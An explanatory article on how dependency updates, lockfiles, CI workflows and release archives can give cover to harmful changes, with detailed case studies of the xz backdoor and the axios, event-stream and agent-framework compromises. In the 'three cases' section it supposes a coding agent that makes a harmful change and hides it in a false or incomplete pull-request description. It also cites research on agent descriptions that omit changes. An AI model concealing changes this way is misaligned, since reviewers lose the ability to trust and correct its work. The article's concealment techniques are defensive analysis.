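# Routine software maintenance as cover for harmful changes by coding agents

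## What is routine maintenance, and how can it conceal a harmful change?

Routine software maintenance is the recurring work that keeps a program running without adding features. Developers switch to newer versions of the outside code the program relies on, adjust the settings that control building and testing, and convert old configuration files to new formats. Programmers call these jobs chores. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted by purpose 221 human-written changes to projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software. Build settings, automated workflows and general housekeeping added up to 21.2%. The figure was 20.7% among 213 changes that developers made with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

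A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes to software with little supervision. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave behind, such as configuration files and co-author lines. They estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 21, 2026, and their update for the end of May raised the range to 31.63% to 38.23%. These figures count projects with some sign of agent use and do not measure how much code the agents wrote. They may also miss projects whose developers have switched the traces off. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in a sample of newly created projects.

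Maintenance chores are frequent and dull, and reviewers have good reason to focus on other changes, so a harmful change hidden in a chore may get past people who would have stopped it in a new feature.

### One update, from proposal to release

Suppose a small web application uses someone else's library to display dates. The application's repository consists of its files and the record of every past change to them. The library is a dependency, and the application lists it in a manifest, a short file that names the packages the project uses directly and the versions it accepts.

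A lockfile sits beside the manifest. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a file that the package manager, the program that downloads dependencies, generates and that developers should not edit by hand. The lockfile records the exact version of every package the project needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. Six of the seven package managers compared in the paper also record a fingerprint of each package, which lets them detect an altered download.

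One day the library's maintainers replace version 4.1 with version 4.2, and an update bot, a program that watches for new versions, detects the release. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, GitHub's bot, Dependabot, compares the manifest with the latest releases and opens a pull request when it finds a newer one. By default it waits until three days after a version's release, except for security updates. A pull request is a proposed change, which someone reviews and then merges or rejects. It contains a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes, and a description, in which Dependabot includes the library's changelog and release notes. GitHub advises the reviewer to check that the tests pass, read the changelog and release notes, and merge. It doesn't list reading the library's new code as a step, and the notes normally come from the people who published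 that code.

The tests run through a continuous integration (CI) workflow, a file that defines how an automated service builds, tests and releases the software. The service often needs secrets, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that give access to other systems. The library's new version runs on that service as soon as the tests use it, and depending on the project's settings, it may have access to those secrets.

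If the tests pass, a maintainer merges the pull request. Some projects use auto-merge, a setting that merges the change without a person deciding to. At the next release, a workflow builds the application, packs its source into a release archive and publishes it. The packaging step may generate or add files, so the archive that users download can differ from the repository and contain files that someone who read every diff has not seen.

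A coding agent can also do the update bot's job. When a developer asks it to update the dependencies, it edits the manifest, has the package manager regenerate the lockfile, runs the tests and writes the description of the change itself. Unlike an update bot, which makes only a narrow set of edits, an agent with ordinary permissions can change anything else in the repository during the same task.

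### What a correct summary can leave out

The pull request for the date library is titled "Update date library from 4.1 to 4.2". The title is accurate, and only one line of the manifest changes. But version 4.2 relies on a small time-zone package that version 4.1 didn't need. The lockfile gains an entry for it, and the application now runs code from a maintainer nobody on the project has heard of. In this example the package is harmless and the title wasn't meant to mislead, but a reviewer who reads only the title approves the new package without knowing about it. According to GitHub's *Dependency review*, this is a normal consequence of updating, because a new version of a direct dependency may bring updated dependencies of its own, and the pull request then contains more changes than its creator expected.

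*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored how well descriptions matched code changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents, and found a poor match in 1.7% of them. Chores had the highest rate of any task type, 4.0%, though that rests on 24 cases out of 600. When checked against a hand-labelled sample, the scoring missed nearly half of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were not real. Among 432 pull requests that human annotators judged partly or wholly misaligned, the most common fault was describing work that the agent had not done (45.4%). Descriptions that omitted significant changes, the fault that matters for concealment, made up 22.0%.

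Overall, then, the descriptions are decent. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their diffs. But similarity is a loose test. Gong and colleagues scored each description by comparing its length with the size of the change, checking whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and comparing its wording with the type of task. A description can do well on all three measures and still fail to mention a package.

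The more changes a pull request contains, the more its description can leave out. Watanabe and colleagues found that 39.9% of the agent-made pull requests in their sample served several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the human-made ones. The most common combination was a new feature with tests for it, which is good practice. Their data come from the first months after Claude Code's release in early 2025, so the proportions may well have shifted since.

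### Four properties that give a change cover

Cover is the degree to which a kind of change lets a harmful instance look normal. It depends on four properties: people expect the change, they seldom read it closely, its effect is hard to see in the diff, and it reaches something powerful. The first three help a harmful change to pass, while the fourth determines how much damage it can do afterward.

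Maintainers expect dependency updates every week, so they rarely ask why one has appeared. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports that in nf-core, a community that builds pipelines for scientific data, maintainers merged 98.46% of the pull requests from the update bot Renovate, half of them within about ten hours. This doesn't show that they merged the updates without careful review. They merged human-written pull requests at nearly the same rate (96.93%) and slightly faster, and sound updates and good tests would also produce a high merge rate. Dependabot's pull requests in the same community succeeded only 72.13% of the time. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites 2017 work by Mirhosseini and Parnin, who found that projects with automated pull requests updated 1.6 times as often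 as others but merged only about a third of what the bots proposed. Updates are routine in all these projects, but whether they are accepted as a matter of course depends on the project.

**Reviewers seldom read maintenance changes closely.** In *On The Impact of Merge Request Deviations on Code Review Practices*, Kansab, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) studied samples of merge requests, another name for pull requests, at a company that makes networking software. They found no comment, assignment or approval on 94% to 96% of library updates, and no review activity on 98% to 100% of changes to build settings and configuration. The finding is partly circular, because they used the number of comments and reviewers, among other signals, to identify these requests as departures from the normal review process. They also point out that colleagues who share an office sometimes review aloud and leave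 no record. They concluded that many such changes could skip review altogether, which would free up time for more important ones. That may be sensible advice for code quality, but it also shows that reviewers have good reason to pay these changes little attention, so urging them to read everything is unlikely to solve the problem.

There is evidence without this circularity for agent instruction files, a newer type of file that tells a coding agent in plain language how to behave in a repository. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review of the instruction change. In 69.0%, the edit came with changes to other files, which competed for the reviewer's attention. The sample included only pull requests with at least one review comment from someone other than the author,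 so the unreviewed share is probably higher among all instruction-file changes.

A harmful change in a dependency update is hard to see in the diff, which shows a version number while the code that changed is somewhere else. Kansab and colleagues report that 64% to 86% of library updates added one or two lines and removed one or two. Those few lines may bring in thousands of changed lines from the library. Lockfiles, by contrast, show too much. Gamage and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, and all five who worked with the JavaScript package managers npm and pnpm found lockfiles too long and hard to read. According to GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request*, the site does not display the diff of a large lockfile by default. GitHub instead offers a list of added, updated and removed packages, but advises reviewers to check the diff as well because the list can miss some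 changes.

None of the developers whom Gamage and colleagues interviewed paid attention to the fingerprints. They trusted the package manager to check them, which is reasonable because software compares long strings better than people do. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the download is the package recorded in the lockfile. If that package was already harmful when it was first recorded, the fingerprint will still match. Lockfiles need not be hard to read, though. The developers who used Rust's or Go's package manager had no complaints about readability, and two of the Rust developers said that they regenerate the lockfile themselves to see whether they get the same result.

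**The change reaches something powerful.** A spelling correction in a user manual is expected and little read, but almost always inconsequential. A dependency, however, runs with whatever access the application has, and a CI workflow may hold the secrets that allow someone to publish a release in the project's name. Workflows also depend on ready-made steps published by other people, which GitHub calls actions, and Dependabot proposes updates for these as it does for libraries. The reach of a change is easy to underestimate when the file looks like documentation. An agent's instruction file is ordinary prose, but Yang and colleagues point out that a single edit to one can redirect the agent's behaviour across a whole repository.

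### Three cases to keep apart

Harm can enter through a chore in three ways, which differ in who knows about it.

In the first case, a coding agent adds or updates a package as part of its task, unaware that the package contains someone else's malicious code, and honestly reports what it did. The opportunity for this is common because agents pick packages without anyone telling them to. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that asked for a feature and never mentioned a dependency. Each agent attempted every task three times. The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 declared the package the researchers had in mind in 146 of 180 runs, and the one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 139. In 29% and 39% of those runs respectively, the agent did not choose the latest version. The experiment measured outdated versions and recorded no attack, so it is evidence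 only that agents are exposed to this risk. It does show that agents now often decide whether to trust an outside package, a decision developers used to make. Agents also sometimes name packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

In the second case, an outsider disguises an attack as routine maintenance. The outsider may be a contributor who hides their real purpose or someone using a maintainer's stolen account, and the attack may look like a version update, a workflow edit or an ordinary release. The xz backdoor of 2024, part of which was present only in the release archives, was an attack of this kind. These attacks don't require AI, but a coding agent may be among those deceived, for example when it reviews the disguised change.

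In the third case, the agent itself makes a harmful change and presents it as routine, either by describing it falsely or by leaving it out of the description. A bad summary is not enough to establish this. The omissions that Gong and colleagues counted may be mistakes, and their data do not show whether any were intentional. Reviewers also accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests with poorly matching descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so mismatches large enough for the score to detect do not seem to be an effective way to conceal a change.

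Most of the public record concerns harmful code imported unknowingly and attacks by outsiders. There is less evidence about agents that conceal harm, and even a long list of poisoned packages doesn't add to it. The cases can overlap in a single incident. For example, an outsider may disguise malicious code as an ordinary new version, and an agent may then install it in good faith while updating a project. Only the outsider has concealed anything, even though the harmful change reached the project in the agent's own pull request.

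## How was the xz backdoor hidden in ordinary upkeep?

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, built around a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two distributions (ready-to-install versions) of the Linux operating system.

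In 2024 an attacker who had become a maintainer of xz planted a backdoor in its compression library, liblzma, that gave access through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts and stops services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Someone reading a change to a compression library would have had little reason to think about server logins. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) think the attacker probably picked xz because of this chain of dependencies and because a single developer ran the project with a small community.

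### From the first patch to the discovery

On October 29, 2021, a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan sent a first patch, which added a file of text-editor settings. Collin began merging Jia Tan's patches in early 2022. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox considers the early patches harmless even in retrospect.

That April, someone signing as Jigar Kumar started complaining on the project's mailing list about patches left waiting. Someone using the name Dennis Ens joined in May, and by June both were urging Collin to hand the project to a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the complainers who used Proton Mail had encryption keys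 created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier, though the accounts could be older than their keys. *Closing the Chain* (2025), which matches each step of the attack to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, gives this pressure a new label.

By the end of 2022 the attacker, Jia Tan, could change the repository directly. Przymus and Durieux classified the project's commits, the individual changes recorded in its history, and found that Jia Tan had contributed more documentation and translation than source code. In 2023 most of the work was upkeep of translations, the build system and automated tests. Jia Tan was active for about two years and five months, and only eight commits, all from 2024, were malicious.

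On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor's code to the repository as test files. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and Debian added it to its development version two days later. In early March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, replaced the test files and published version 5.6.1 on March 9. On March 25, an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian for another version update, this time to 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian made the update on March 27.

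Meanwhile, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed that remote logins on his Debian test machines used too much processor time, and had also seen Valgrind errors. On March 29, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.3 without it. He had first suspected Debian's package, then found that the xz project itself was distributing the malicious code. The backdoor let anyone with a particular key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

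The compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of the distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Bruce Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* describes the discovery as pretty much an accident, made weeks before the code would have entered the main Debian and Red Hat releases. Freund found both of his clues by running the software rather than by reading a change.

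### Test files that nobody could read

A reviewer of the February commit would have seen a few new compressed files added to a folder full of them. People can't read the diff of a compressed file. Developers of a decompression library also need damaged and unusual inputs to check that it handles them safely. According to the folder's description, written long before Jia Tan appeared, people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, and no better "source code" for them existed. A reviewer therefore had a good reason not to ask where new files came from.

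Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer who audited the package in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (2025), found the commit sloppy in familiar ways: it had no explanatory message, went straight into the main code without a pull request, and added test data that no test used. He thinks only another xz developer could have recognised the last point as suspicious, and even that is doubtful. Freund also wrote that no test used the files in version 5.6.0, but Collin explains in his commit-by-commit review on Tukaani, the project's website, that the test script automatically tries to decompress any matching files in the folder. A reviewer who asked which test used the files could therefore have received a satisfactory answer.

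Asking the contributor how to regenerate the test file would have been harder to deflect. Commenting on the Linux news site LWN, rra (2024), in *A few relevant quotes*, proposed requiring instructions detailed enough to regenerate a test file and compare the result. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, likewise recommend storing the commands that create test files, and running them when the tests start, instead of storing the binaries.

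Jia Tan nearly raised the question of how the test files were made without being asked. When the backdoor caused Valgrind errors and its files had to be replaced, the commit message said that the originals were made using random data from the author's machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them. This sounded like better practice, but a reviewer could have asked for the program and the starting value. No honest test generator would have produced those files.

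### A build script that existed only in the archive

The test files did nothing on their own. The code that activated them was in a build script, one of the files that control how source code becomes a working program. That script was only in the release archives.

xz used Autotools, an old and widespread family of build tools that generates many scripts when a maintainer prepares a release. Maintainers by custom put these scripts in the archive and leave them out of the repository, so that users can build the program without installing Autotools. The differences are large even when everything is in order. For the clean version 5.8.1, Kekäläinen lists dozens of files that the archive contains and the repository does not, including a single configuration script of 26,434 lines.

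The malicious file was an altered copy of a standard Autotools helper. Anyone who compared it with the original would have found a higher version number, a current copyright year and some obscure new lines in a file that was already obscure. In *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox calls these changes fairly plausible. The only oddity Kekäläinen found was the version number, which was 30 where other packages had 3 or 5. He thinks a very experienced Autotools user might possibly have noticed it, but he doesn't recommend checking for such things by eye. Still, comparing the supposedly standard file with the copy its original developers publish would have reduced the lines that needed explaining from tens of thousands of generated ones to a few dozen.

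Jia Tan also added the helper's name to the repository's list of ignored files. Lins and colleagues describe this as essential preparation for the attack. In notes on Tukaani, Collin says the entry was correct because Autotools generates the file along with several similar ones. Both descriptions can be true, and a reviewer who looked up the convention would have found that the edit followed it.

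A smaller piece of sabotage was visible in the public repository. In late February, an edit to the build settings introduced a one-character error that made the build treat a Linux security feature as unavailable on every system. The feature limits what the xz program can do if someone takes control of it. Cox notes that the record lists Collin as the change's committer, and thinks Collin probably overlooked the error. Building the program on a system known to have the feature and checking that it was on would have revealed the problem, while rereading the line might not have.

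Packagers, who prepare software for a distribution, took the finished archive from the project's release page, where it carried a valid signature from a recognised maintainer. The page also offered GitHub's automatically generated copy of the repository, but packagers normally used the maintainer's version. Lins and colleagues traced roughly 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends and found that only 10 were built from the automatic copy. They could not work out where the code for nine came from. Like the fingerprint in a lockfile, the signature was genuine but limited in what it proved. It showed only that Jia Tan, who was entitled to make the archive, had done so.

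Before the backdoor, Jia Tan had also made several releases that appear to have been clean. Collin has since checked the archives Jia Tan made for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 through 5.4.6 and found nothing malicious. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to version 5.4.2 in March 2023, but Collin says he built and signed that archive himself.

Collin had checked one archive, for version 5.4.5, before its release. Its files had the wrong owners and permissions, and he suspected that Jia Tan had used the wrong packaging command. According to Collin's notes on Tukaani, Jia Tan would not admit to such a simple mistake, although admitting it would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built, found no other fault and let the release go ahead. That was a reasonable decision about a harmless archive. But an attacker can release several harmless archives before a malicious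 one, so a second person has to check at every release whether they can produce the same archive from the repository.

### Settings at an outside testing service

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests important open-source programs with malformed input to find crashes. In March 2023 Jia Tan requested that their address replace Collin's as the main contact for xz. Collin approved the request and confirmed that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. The change accurately reflected how the two divided the work, since Collin was overworked and Jia Tan now handled bug reports.

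In June, Hans Jansen contributed a feature called ifunc, which lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts. The stated purpose was a small gain in speed, but the backdoor later depended on the feature. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build xz without ifunc, saying it was incompatible with the service's checks. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot labelled the pull request ready to merge because its author had contributed to the xz configuration before and was a listed contact for the project, and Google quickly accepted it. The harmless change of address in March had helped to meet the condition for automatic approval. A Google engineer pointed out afterward that developers decide which parts of their projects OSS-Fuzz tests.

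The reviewer therefore saw a small settings change, a technical reason and an author with the right role. Lins and colleagues accept that the incompatibility was real, and Cox thinks the request may have been innocuous taken alone. But the request left out that a new piece of start-up code, in a library that login servers load, would now go untested. Someone could have asked, preferably Collin rather than Jia Tan, which code would go untested and what would test it instead. That might have drawn attention to ifunc, but the service's tests of the repository's code would not have set off the backdoor, because its trigger was missing from the repository.

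### Would better checks have stopped it?

Within hours of Freund's report, developers began arguing about whether close review would have caught the attacker. On LWN, rra argued that the attacker had not been careful enough to survive close inspection, citing the test files and commit messages that misdescribed their commits. Another commenter, pizza, replied that demanding more work from the same people cannot solve a shortage of skilled people. He added that he had committed mysterious-looking test files himself, and that bad intent was visible only afterward. rra conceded that they would probably have missed the signs too.

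Kekäläinen concludes that a diligent engineer could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor while importing xz into Debian. This conflicts less than it seems with rra's questions, which are for the people who accept a contribution. Kekäläinen is writing about packagers, who receive a finished release and may know little about the project's tests. The evidence favours putting the effort into reviewing contributions before they are accepted, when the contributor is still available to answer.

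More maintainers might have supplied that effort, but the attacker got in through the demand for another maintainer. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes review by several parties, verified provenance and monitoring of contributors' behaviour, and claims that these would have countered the attack. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second authorised person to approve each change. xz did have a second person, Collin, whose notes on Tukaani show that he corrected Jia Tan's bugs, reversed a commit he disliked and, in one case, accepted additions he considered useless because Jia Tan kept insisting. He also writes that he never reviewed anything in the folder that holds the project's CI workflows, and he left it out of his review after the attack. A second approver helps only with the files that person reads, and only if the approver is independent of the attacker,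 who could invent a reviewer just as someone invented Jigar Kumar.

Watching contributors for suspicious patterns has a similar problem. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) treats the stages of the attack, such as the gradual transfer of control, as possible warning signs. According to the same paper, Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. But Przymus and Durieux argue that these patterns often cannot be told apart from those of a skilled, enthusiastic volunteer, and projects like xz badly need such volunteers.

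The sharpest disagreement was over whether the malicious code would have been easier to notice in the repository than in the release archive. In *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) doubted that anyone would have noticed it in the repository, and argued that the mismatch between the repository and the archive made it easy to spot. Someone suggested in reply that the attacker had kept the trigger out of the repository because a commit would have been more visible. In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat expected that if Debian had built from repositories, the attacker would simply have put everything there. The person who answered him was unsure of the benefit of building from repositories, but noted that more developers now build and test from the repository, so more of them would have been running the malicious code.

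mdeslaur overstates the point about the mismatch, since slow logins led Freund to the backdoor and the mismatch helped him explain it. Bernat is right that closing the gap would not have made an attack impossible. It would have forced the attacker to put the trigger where each change has an author, a date and a possible reader, and that seems worth having. The difficulty is that honest archives differ too. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, by the developer Simon Josefsson, calls auditing those differences hard and boring work for humans and argues that their time would be better spent on the actual source code.

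Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, therefore proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. He tried this with the compromised xz on NixOS, a distribution he helps develop, and the two results were identical because the backdoor was designed to activate only in package builds for Debian, Fedora and related distributions. When he imitated those conditions, the library built from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method therefore works only if the tester builds under the conditions the attacker targeted.

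A different chore almost ended the attack by chance. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, as part of an effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project merged the change on March 5. Cox writes that this would apparently have defeated the backdoor, and reports speculation that it hurried the attacker. Removing the dependency limited how far a bad change in xz could reach, and the developer didn't need to know about Jia Tan to do it.

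### Who did it, and what is left of it

No published analysis has established who Jia Tan was. Shortly after the discovery, an administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible. Lins and colleagues inferred from the operation's length and complexity that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind it, but they call this speculation. In 2025, Przymus and Durieux found other accounts with similarly narrow activity but no direct links between them. They leave open whether the ifunc contribution was part of the plan or a genuine improvement.

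The compromised package had spread to Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE, Arch Linux and the Homebrew package manager, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Not all of these systems met the conditions the backdoor needed to work. Some distributions had trouble returning to an older version because their tools are designed to install newer ones.

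In March 2025, Malka could still retrieve the compromised archive from the NixOS download cache, although GitHub and the project had deleted their copies. The malicious test files also remain in the history of the official xz repository. Collin, writing under the user name Larhzu (2024), explains in *xz backdoor* that the project decided not to rewrite the history to remove them. Without the trigger, the files are harmless, apart from setting off antivirus programs.

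### How far the comparison with coding agents goes

Jia Tan worked on documentation, translations, tests, build settings and releases, and coding agents now do much of the same work. Whether a person or an agent makes them, eight harmful commits among hundreds of useful ones are hard to find by sampling, and a reviewer who has approved fifty changes from the same source comes to expect the next one to be fine. Collin took two months to review Jia Tan's commits, from the discovery of the backdoor until he published the finished review on May 29, 2024. If an agent made changes faster than Jia Tan did, reviewers would have more to re-examine after a similar discovery.

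Coding agents can also have trusted access, but they get it differently. Jia Tan needed about 14 months, and apparently the help of invented supporters, to get permission to change the repository. A developer can give an agent that permission as soon as they start using it. The xz case is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent would take to make a harmful change, and remedies that focus on a contributor's past are less effective for agents. For example, Lins and colleagues discuss verifying the legal identity of new maintainers, which would identify the person running an agent but reveal nothing about what the agent will do.

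The largest difference is that the xz backdoor was planned. Somebody chose xz for its indirect connection to OpenSSH, prepared a feature eight months before using it, split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive, and lobbied distributions to adopt the new version quickly. Each part could pass review because its purpose depended on the others. An agent that unknowingly installs a malicious package or makes a damaging mistake has no such plan, so a careful check of that one change is more likely to catch the problem. The xz record provides no evidence about whether an agent would form such a plan itself.

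AI could more directly help the next human attacker like Jia Tan, who used a grammar checker to find easy contributions. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan also used automatic translation, and they expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to gain. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, as projects already do with Dependabot, so that people don't earn trust for work a program did.

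Collin could not see what happened on Jia Tan's computer and had to trust the story that the test files were randomly generated. But a team that runs its own coding agent can record the commands it executes, so a reviewer can look up where a binary file came from.

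## How have dependency updates brought harmful code into projects?

People installed the backdoored version of xz by updating to the next release, as maintainers usually advise. Other attackers have relied on the same habit with far less preparation. They took over a package that many programs already used, published a new version, and let routine updates deliver it to users.

### What one changed line brings in

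When a version number in a manifest changes, the package manager fetches the new release from a registry, a public server where developers publish packages. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) compared consecutive versions of the most downloaded packages in four registries and found that the median update changed only 51 lines. Many updates are therefore short enough to read, but they doubt that reading every update is practical, because a project may have hundreds of direct and indirect dependencies. An update can also be much longer if the project skips several versions and receives all their changes at once, or if the update adds a new package, which may have thousands of lines.

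An unfamiliar package name is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can find in a lockfile diff. The diff doesn't show who published a package or whether a release matches anything in its project's repository. It does show new package hashes, but every legitimate update changes those too.

A project can also receive a new release without any diff. Manifests often accept a range of versions, such as any 1.x release from 1.13 onward. Without a lockfile, an installation may fetch the newest release in that range.

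The new code may run before anyone uses it. npm, for example, lets a package include a script that runs automatically after installation. Some packages need this to compile a component for a particular computer. But the script has the permissions of the developer or CI workflow that started the installation. If a bot opens a pull request and the automated tests install the new version, a malicious script can run on the testing service before anyone reviews the pull request. Rejecting the update afterward keeps it out of the project but doesn't undo what the script did.

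### The axios compromise

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests to web servers, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*. In March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a company contacted its lead maintainer. The maintainer's post-mortem, quoted by Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, describes a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, followed by a video meeting. There, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. They installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the npm account. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency.

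At 00:21 UTC on March 31, the attacker used the account to publish axios 1.14.1, and about 40 minutes later published 0.30.4, a malicious version for users of an older series. Tafani-Dereeper found that 1.14.1 had the same source code as the previous version. The only meaningful change was a new dependency in axios's manifest, a package less than a day old whose name resembled that of a well-known cryptography library. Axios never used the package, but the package's install script downloaded malware. Because axios still worked, a project's tests could still pass.

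Someone who read the lockfile diff of an affected project could have seen the new package's name. Other signs were visible only in the registry. It held verifiable evidence, called provenance, that the project's automated workflow had published version 1.14.0. Version 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's account, without provenance, and Microsoft notes that the repository had no matching commit or release tag.

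Outsiders noticed the attack within about 40 minutes and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another maintainer warned users and contacted npm, but couldn't block the compromised account, which had higher permissions. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

Update bots had acted much sooner. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, searched public GitHub repositories for upgrades to the malicious versions and found that Dependabot had made the first one five minutes after publication. At least 895 public repositories upgraded. Of the 527 still available when GitGuardian examined them, 313 had received the upgrade directly and 214 through a pull request. Bots had opened 154 of the pull requests, including 111 by Dependabot and 30 by Renovate.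 Projects merged 95 of the 154, using a bot to merge 50 of them. In the generator-jhipster project, a bot proposed the upgrade 40 minutes after the malicious release, and auto-merge accepted it 16 minutes later.

GitGuardian concludes that automation delivered the malware, which is true of many of these projects. But the 313 direct changes are the larger group, and the published figures do not show how many of those came from people. Limiting auto-merge would have affected at most the 50 pull requests that bots merged.

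The sample also covers only public repositories, and the figures on pull requests exclude 368 that had become unavailable, which may have differed from the rest. GitGuardian could not detect developers who installed the bad version without committing a change. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* relays a report from the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring tool detected suspicious network contact in over 12,000 projects. The 895 repositories are therefore a minimum, and they count recorded upgrades rather than infected computers. GitGuardian doesn't report how many projects with update bots avoided the release, or how often the same projects merge harmless axios updates, so the 95 merges cannot show whether maintainers were less careful than usual.

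The damage could have been worse if the malware had worked properly. Tafani-Dereeper found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions, and the Linux version crashed in containers, the isolated environments in which many CI jobs run. The attack still reached well-resourced companies, including OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a workflow that signs the company's macOS applications downloaded and ran version 1.14.1. This workflow had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, and it found no evidence of altered software or stolen user data. It replaced the certificate anyway, so macOS users had to update their applications. OpenAI blamed the workflow's configuration, which referred to an outside component by a label that can move to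 newer code and set no waiting period for new packages. Dependabot had no default waiting period at the time either. GitHub announced one in July 2026, in a notice cited by *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*.

### An older case and a more recent one

An attacker used an added dependency in much the same way in 2018. event-stream was a popular npm package whose author no longer wanted to maintain it. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* recounts how a contributor called right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions, gained the author's trust and became the package's owner. In September, right9ctrl released a version with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, created for the attack. Its files on GitHub looked harmless, but the copy published on npm contained the harmful code. The code was meant to steal from users of Copay, a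 Bitcoin wallet that relied on event-stream, and it did nothing noticeable in most other programs.

That made it hard to find. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* gives November 26 as the date its security team received the report, more than two months after the new dependency appeared. By then there had been 8 million downloads, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). The discovery was partly luck, because the malicious code used an outdated function that triggered a warning, and someone looked into it. A waiting period of a few days would have kept out the malicious axios release but not this one.

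Microsoft publishes its Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, on PyPI, the main registry for Python. On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions 33 minutes apart. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that they stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub's CI service. The code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used the framework, so a reviewer who checked where the application called the package would have underestimated the risk.

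Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the package had about 190,000 downloads a month and that the company detected each malicious version within three minutes of publication. Both versions were gone from PyPI less than an hour after the first upload. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the service receiving the stolen data captured at most 50 requests, though even one could contain working credentials. The cause had not been confirmed when Read's account appeared on the day of the attack. The framework's repository had no release matching the first malicious version, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Legitimate releases came in two formats, alongside a core package of the same version, but the first malicious version came in one format and relied on the previous core version.

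In both 2026 cases, someone who couldn't interpret the code would still have found a problem by comparing the package with its repository. The comparison has to account for each project's habits, however. Imtiaz and Williams could not analyse 17.0% of the updates they had selected because the repository had no tag for the release, so a missing tag matters more in a project that has always tagged its releases.

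### How much of the new code has anyone reviewed?

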